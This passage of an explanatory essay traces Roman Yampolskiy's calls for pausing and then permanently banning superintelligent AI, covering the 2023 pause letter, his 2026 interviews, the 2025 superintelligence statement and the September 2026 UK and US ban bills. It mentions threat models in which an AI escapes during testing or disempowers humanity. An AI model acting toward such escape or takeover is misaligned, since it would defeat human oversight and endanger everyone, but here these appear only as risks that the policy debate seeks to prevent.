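His estimate of the time needed explains much of this. Researchers had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023. He thought making superhuman AI safe, meaning only that it would not kill everyone, could easily take half as long. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold and lower the permitted size of training runs as algorithms improved. They would also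 have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

Yudkowsky was in one respect less pessimistic than Yampolskiy. He wrote that humanity could in principle survive creating something much smarter than itself, given precision, preparation and new scientific insights. Yampolskiy denies that humans could keep control of such a system indefinitely, whatever they learned. Yet Yampolskiy signed the letter and Yudkowsky refused, so their choices can't be explained simply by how hard each thought the problem was.

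Much of Yudkowsky's objection was about what the public would learn from the letter. Some people hearing about the risk of extinction for the first time had concluded that perhaps nobody should build AGI. He thought this reaction was sane, and that they deserved to be told how bad things were, not that six months would fix it. In an addendum two days later, he said he did not expect governments to adopt his own proposal either, so he was not objecting because he had a more realistic plan.

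This is a serious argument for refusing. A campaign for a six-month pause suggests that six months would be about enough, and anyone who later asks for an indefinite halt looks extreme by comparison. But a modest demand may also make people more willing to discuss a larger one, which is roughly what Tegmark said he had hoped for. Yudkowsky also had an essay in TIME to explain his refusal, whereas if Yampolskiy had simply left his name off, hardly anyone would have noticed or understood why.

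### Does a signature endorse the letter's optimism?

The best argument for signing starts from Yudkowsky's concession that the moratorium would be an improvement. If a policy is better than the alternative and a signature makes it slightly more likely, that is a reason to sign, even for someone who dislikes the drafting. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, gave Struckman and Kupiec a similar account of his decision, saying that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, so "You weigh it up." Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious. That would have helped Yampolskiy's cause even if the protocols were worthless.

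Signing the letter lent a person's reputation to all of its text. Struckman and Kupiec write that expert signatures gave it the credibility behind its rise to fame. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, described the moratorium as a way to give safety and interpretability research a bit more time to catch up. A reader who took it that way and saw Yampolskiy's name would reasonably assume he thought catching up was possible. The institute said in its FAQ that signatories did not all agree with the letter "a hundred percent", but that disclaimer is much less prominent than a signature.

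The opinion article in Scientific American uses Yampolskiy's 2022 paper to argue that the control problem has no solution, and its headline says safety research "only enables" the dangers of superintelligence. If that is right, the letter's plan for the six months was harmful as well as futile. Yampolskiy accepts part of this. He told Fridman that progress in explaining AI systems could also help those systems improve themselves, and that perhaps all safety research has this problem. The letter asked laboratories to do this kind of work by making their systems more interpretable.

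He does not conclude that safety research should stop. In the same interview he said that any work in a safety direction seemed a good idea "because we are not slowing down", and the next month he told UofL News that there should be more research into how neural networks function. Researchers were going to do this work with or without a pause, and it is probably less dangerous while the largest training runs are on hold. His mixed view of safety research therefore gave him a reason to dislike the letter's wording but little reason to oppose the pause.

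His later remarks suggest that he does not mind allies whose reasons differ from his. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), the host described Americans who oppose data centres because of electricity prices and water use. Yampolskiy called them "directionally aligned" and said he was happy with what they were doing, although he was not sure their reasons were correct. He said this more than three years after the letter. Praising protesters is also easier than signing a text, because it does not put his name to their reasons.

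## What stronger measures has Yampolskiy called for since, and could they work?

In July 2024, 16 months after the pause letter, Yampolskiy wanted nobody to build general superintelligence until someone proved that a safety mechanism scales to any level of intelligence. By September 2026 he was saying that a pause is not enough and the ban must be permanent. The change is smaller than it sounds, because he never expected anyone to find the proof, but he did become more specific about who should impose the halt.

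### From public pressure to a government ban

In the 2024 interview with UofL News, Yampolskiy wanted people to press the fastest-moving developers "to slow down, to stop, to look in the other direction", and voters to choose politicians who understand the technology. He named no enforcer. He gave governments a larger role in three 2026 interviews: with the British discussion show Triggernometry in April, with The Great Simplification on 1 September, and with the cosmologist Brian Keating on his podcast Into the Impossible, on an uncertain date.

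| Interview | What should stop | Who would enforce it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UofL News, July 2024 | Development of general superintelligence | Nobody named | Proof that a safety mechanism scales to any level of intelligence |
| Triggernometry, April 2026 | Building general superintelligence, and training models on every kind of data | The US and China, by agreement, with pressure on all companies to stop together | No end stated |
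| The Great Simplification, September 2026 | All training of general superintelligence | The US and China, by pressing the top laboratories | Nothing |
| Into the Impossible, 2026 | Development of frontier models, the most capable general ones | Governments, through a moratorium | Someone solving control |

Yampolskiy never says how many years a pause should last. Keating offered him three imaginary buttons, one of which would pause frontier models for ten years without loopholes. Yampolskiy chose none of them and asked for a pause "contingent on someone solving control", essentially his answer to Fridman in 2024. The date of the Keating interview is uncertain, so it is impossible to tell whether he moved from a conditional pause to a permanent ban or from a ban to a pause.

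Yampolskiy may not see much difference between a conditional moratorium and a permanent ban. On the podcast The Great Simplification, he demanded a permanent ban but also said it would be wonderful if the companies found a way to control their systems, because that would solve the whole problem. The difference matters more to legislators. Under a conditional moratorium, someone must judge the evidence that a system can be controlled, and companies will press them to accept weak evidence. A permanent ban avoids that problem, but a researcher who had solved control could only ask for its repeal.

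The halt would have to cover training as well as release. Yampolskiy argued on The Great Simplification that a system may be able to escape while its developers are still testing it.

He also doubts that governments will act. On Triggernometry he said that "you can't regulate this away", because a law against killing humanity would achieve nothing. Governments would need specific bans, and he did not think politicians were willing to pass them. By September he saw some positive signs, though none comes close to a permanent ban: the US government had banned a few models, at least two laboratories had paused cutting-edge development for a couple of weeks, and perhaps 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the government for a way to slow down.

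When the host asked whether humanity could stop at narrow tools, Yampolskiy replied that "not doing things is very easy". That is true of humanity as a whole, but he explained in the same interview that a laboratory that stops alone is replaced by another, so each has a reason to continue until all of them stop.

### Where does narrow AI end?

As an alternative, Yampolskiy proposes getting the benefits of AI from systems built for one job. He told Triggernometry that developers should train only on relevant data, such as breast cancer data for a model that detects breast cancer. His favourite example is protein folding, where a specialised system solved an important problem and its creators won a Nobel Prize. Such a model does not drive cars or play chess, and a person decides when to use it.

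This suggests judging whether a system is narrow by the range of its training data and by whether a human chooses its tasks. But Yampolskiy told Keating in an interview that he would love to see someone train a model purely on natural data, such as prime numbers, the digits of pi and DNA, to find out whether it became a "proto AGI". If such a model might become one, restricting the training data does not guarantee a narrow system.

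The second test is hard to apply to a product that changes. Yampolskiy told Keating that a Tesla's self-driving software was historically narrow and "exactly how we should be doing AI", but complained that the company was now adding more to it. A tool could become a general agent gradually, without any single update making it one. He would also let mathematical research continue under a moratorium, but the recent proofs that impressed him came from the latest language models, which are general systems. A company that wanted AI to do better mathematics would therefore have a good reason to train a better general model.

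It isn't clear that Yampolskiy wants to draw the line between narrow and general AI. He told Keating that AI can mean a narrow tool, a human-level system or superintelligence, and described the human-level systems that companies are building now as seemingly very useful. He called only superintelligence the "replacement for humanity". He also thinks a weak form of AGI already exists.

One workable reading is a freeze, in which companies keep selling today's general models and working on specialised systems but train no stronger general models. Regulators would mostly have to judge new training runs, but they would still need a rule for a very large model trained only on biology or mathematics. In the earlier Daily Philosophy interview, Yampolskiy doubted that anyone could reliably tell potentially general systems from narrow ones, and he does not resolve that doubt in his 2026 interviews.

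Limiting AI to narrow tools would also mean giving up a large economic gain. On Triggernometry, Yampolskiy put the value of free cognitive and physical labour at about $10 trillion a year and said this prospect justified the AI companies' valuations. Specialised tools cannot replace an employee who can learn any job. In 2024 he had counted free labour among the things humanity could look forward to. On The Great Simplification, he expected a more modest benefit in a world without superintelligence, where tools would make people more productive.

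### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

The organisers of the pause letter published a much shorter text on 22 October 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the signatories want to ban developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. The proposed ban has no time limit or named enforcer.

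This is close to a conditional pause, with public support as an extra condition. Stuart Russell, who signed it, similarly told reporters that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His comment appears in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction*.

The statement's safety condition, broad scientific consensus, is weaker than the proof Yampolskiy asks for, because scientists could agree while some doubt remained, or agree and be wrong. He might consider the condition on public support impossible to meet. He told UofL News that eight billion people cannot meaningfully consent to the experiment because nobody understands what they would be consenting to. Someone with his views could still sign this more comfortably than the pause letter, because the statement does not assume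 that adequate safety protocols can be written.

It is unconfirmed whether Yampolskiy signed the letter against building superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports over 50,000 signatories, and the Future of Life Institute soon counted almost 65,000. The institute's newsletter names only a few, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, so Yampolskiy's absence from it is little evidence that he didn't sign. On Triggernometry he said that "we got maybe 100,000 people" to sign a letter against building superintelligence, presumably this one. The "we" shows that he sided with the signatories, but he did not say that he had signed.

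It is also unclear whether Yampolskiy signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence text from May 2023 that does not call for a halt. His name is not among the prominent ones at the top of its list, but he may have signed without being listed there. Of these three public statements, the pause letter is the only one with good evidence of his signature.

### If one country stops

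Konstantin Kisin, a co-host of Triggernometry, raised the usual objection that if America doesn't build superintelligence, China will. Yampolskiy called this "the dumbest argument ever" but accepted a limited version of it. He said that while AI remains a tool below human level, the country with the smarter drones wins on the battlefield. Once a system is superintelligent and nobody can control it, he argued, it makes no difference who built it.

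Kisin replied that governments might sign an agreement and cheat, as some have done with nuclear weapons. Yampolskiy answered that a nuclear weapon does nothing until someone decides to use it, but creating an uncontrolled superintelligence is enough to kill everyone.

If both governments believed this, neither would have a reason to build a superintelligence in secret. But a government may think it has a good chance of keeping control. If it considers extinction nine times as bad as world domination would be good, cheating looks worthwhile only if it puts its chance of control above 90%. Overconfident leaders could be that sure. More cautious ones could still gain by stopping just short of superintelligence, though nobody knows how to locate that point.

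Yampolskiy relies on self-interest to bring the United States and China together. He argues that neither the Chinese Communist Party nor an American president wants to lose power to a machine, and that Chinese scientists who discuss the danger with foreign colleagues must be doing so with official approval. These are reasonable grounds for negotiating, but inspectors would still need a way to find hidden training runs. In 2024 he dismissed many limits on training runs as "safety theater", and he has not explained what would make a treaty easier to enforce.

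Yampolskiy told Keating that bans on human cloning, chemical weapons and biological weapons are precedents, and that China imprisoned a scientist for human cloning. He probably meant He Jiankui, whom a Chinese court jailed in 2019 for editing the genes of human embryos rather than cloning them. The case suggests that China will punish researchers who break such a rule. But the court acted after the children were born, and by Yampolskiy's argument, prosecuting someone after they had built superintelligence would be too late.

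### Falling costs

On The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy said that shortages of energy and materials would not slow AI enough, partly because the cost of using it was "basically collapsing". The same trend makes a long ban harder to maintain. If, for illustration, the cost of training a model to a given level halved every year, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in ten years and $1,000 in twenty. However, the price of using a model is only indirect evidence about the price of training one.

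A ban would probably slow this decline, since fewer people would be improving the algorithms and building the largest chip clusters. Regulators could also keep lowering the permitted size of a training run, as Yudkowsky proposed. That could work for years while only a few companies can afford the runs. Yampolskiy noted that only the US and China can build the most advanced models, and that other countries cannot "yet". A permanent ban would eventually have to cover everyone with an ordinary computer. Yampolskiy had raised this problem with Fridman but offered no solution in the 2026 interviews.

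A permanent ban also resembles the "perpetual safety machine" that Yampolskiy says nobody can build, because a single successful violation, anywhere and at any time, could defeat it. Even if the chance of one were only 1% a year, the ban would probably fail within a century. His remark on The Great Simplification that groups of people can control one person, because humans are roughly equal in intelligence and power, partly answers this objection. Police have a better chance of catching a rogue programmer than people have of outwitting a superintelligence. This is a good reason to prefer a ban to an attempt at control, but it doesn't ensure that the ban would last.

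### What would people give up, and what is a pause for?

Yampolskiy agrees that a safe superintelligence would be valuable. In his profile on the Future of Life Institute's website, he writes that one aligned with human values "would be the greatest invention ever made". He answers the objection about lost benefits by arguing that narrow AI can provide most of them. He even thinks a narrow system could cure ageing by resetting some limit in human DNA on how often the body can renew itself, though he is a computer scientist speculating about biology.

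A ban on superintelligence would sacrifice achievable benefits only if the technology can be controlled. About 60 million people die each year, so a ten-year halt would lose 600 million lives if superintelligence could have prevented every death. With eight billion people alive, the halt would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the probability of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points. Someone who puts the total risk at 1% should therefore oppose the halt. Yampolskiy considers extinction almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence, so he should support it, provided that it prevents extinction and doesn't merely postpone it.

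In 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked what a pause is for. Yampolskiy answers only indirectly in the three interviews from that year. He told Keating that a halt could "buy us some time" for research and that he would be very happy if someone found a solution next year. But he does not expect one, so research cannot be his main reason for an indefinite halt. He sees the halt itself as the benefit, because people stay alive and in charge, with useful tools. When Keating asked whether he would skip ahead ten years, he said he wanted "10 extra years, not 10 less". This position is coherent, but it makes the ban's durability more important, because he has no other plan for when it fails.

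### The bills of September 2026

Yampolskiy doubted that politicians would pass specific bans. Five months later, lawmakers in Britain and the United States proposed such bans. There is no sign that he was involved in either bill.

The campaign group ControlAI drafted the British bill, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that the bill covers AI that could seriously damage national security by neutralising or evading human authorities. It would create criminal offences, curb work on precursors and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Private members' bills like this rarely become law without government support.

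On 3 September, US Senator Bernie Sanders announced his plan for a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to seek one. He and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part would include AGI. Offenders could spend up to 20 years in prison.

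The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and separately pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency could meet that condition even if no one had solved the control problem, but the ban on superintelligence would remain.

The bill also has a boundary problem. It prohibits any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate AI research. In a Reason opinion article, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen pointed out that the sponsors had said today's models can do this. If they are right, the bill would outlaw systems that companies already use. Congress may find that too broad, but Yampolskiy's argument gives lawmakers a reason to act before superintelligence exists, and doing so means banning some systems that are not yet superintelligent.

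The bill's prospects were poor from the start because the Trump administration and the Republican majority in Congress favoured rapid AI development. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. In late November it was still a proposal, and by then Casar was talking about a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, limited to AI that designs and builds better AI, which he thought might attract some Republican support.
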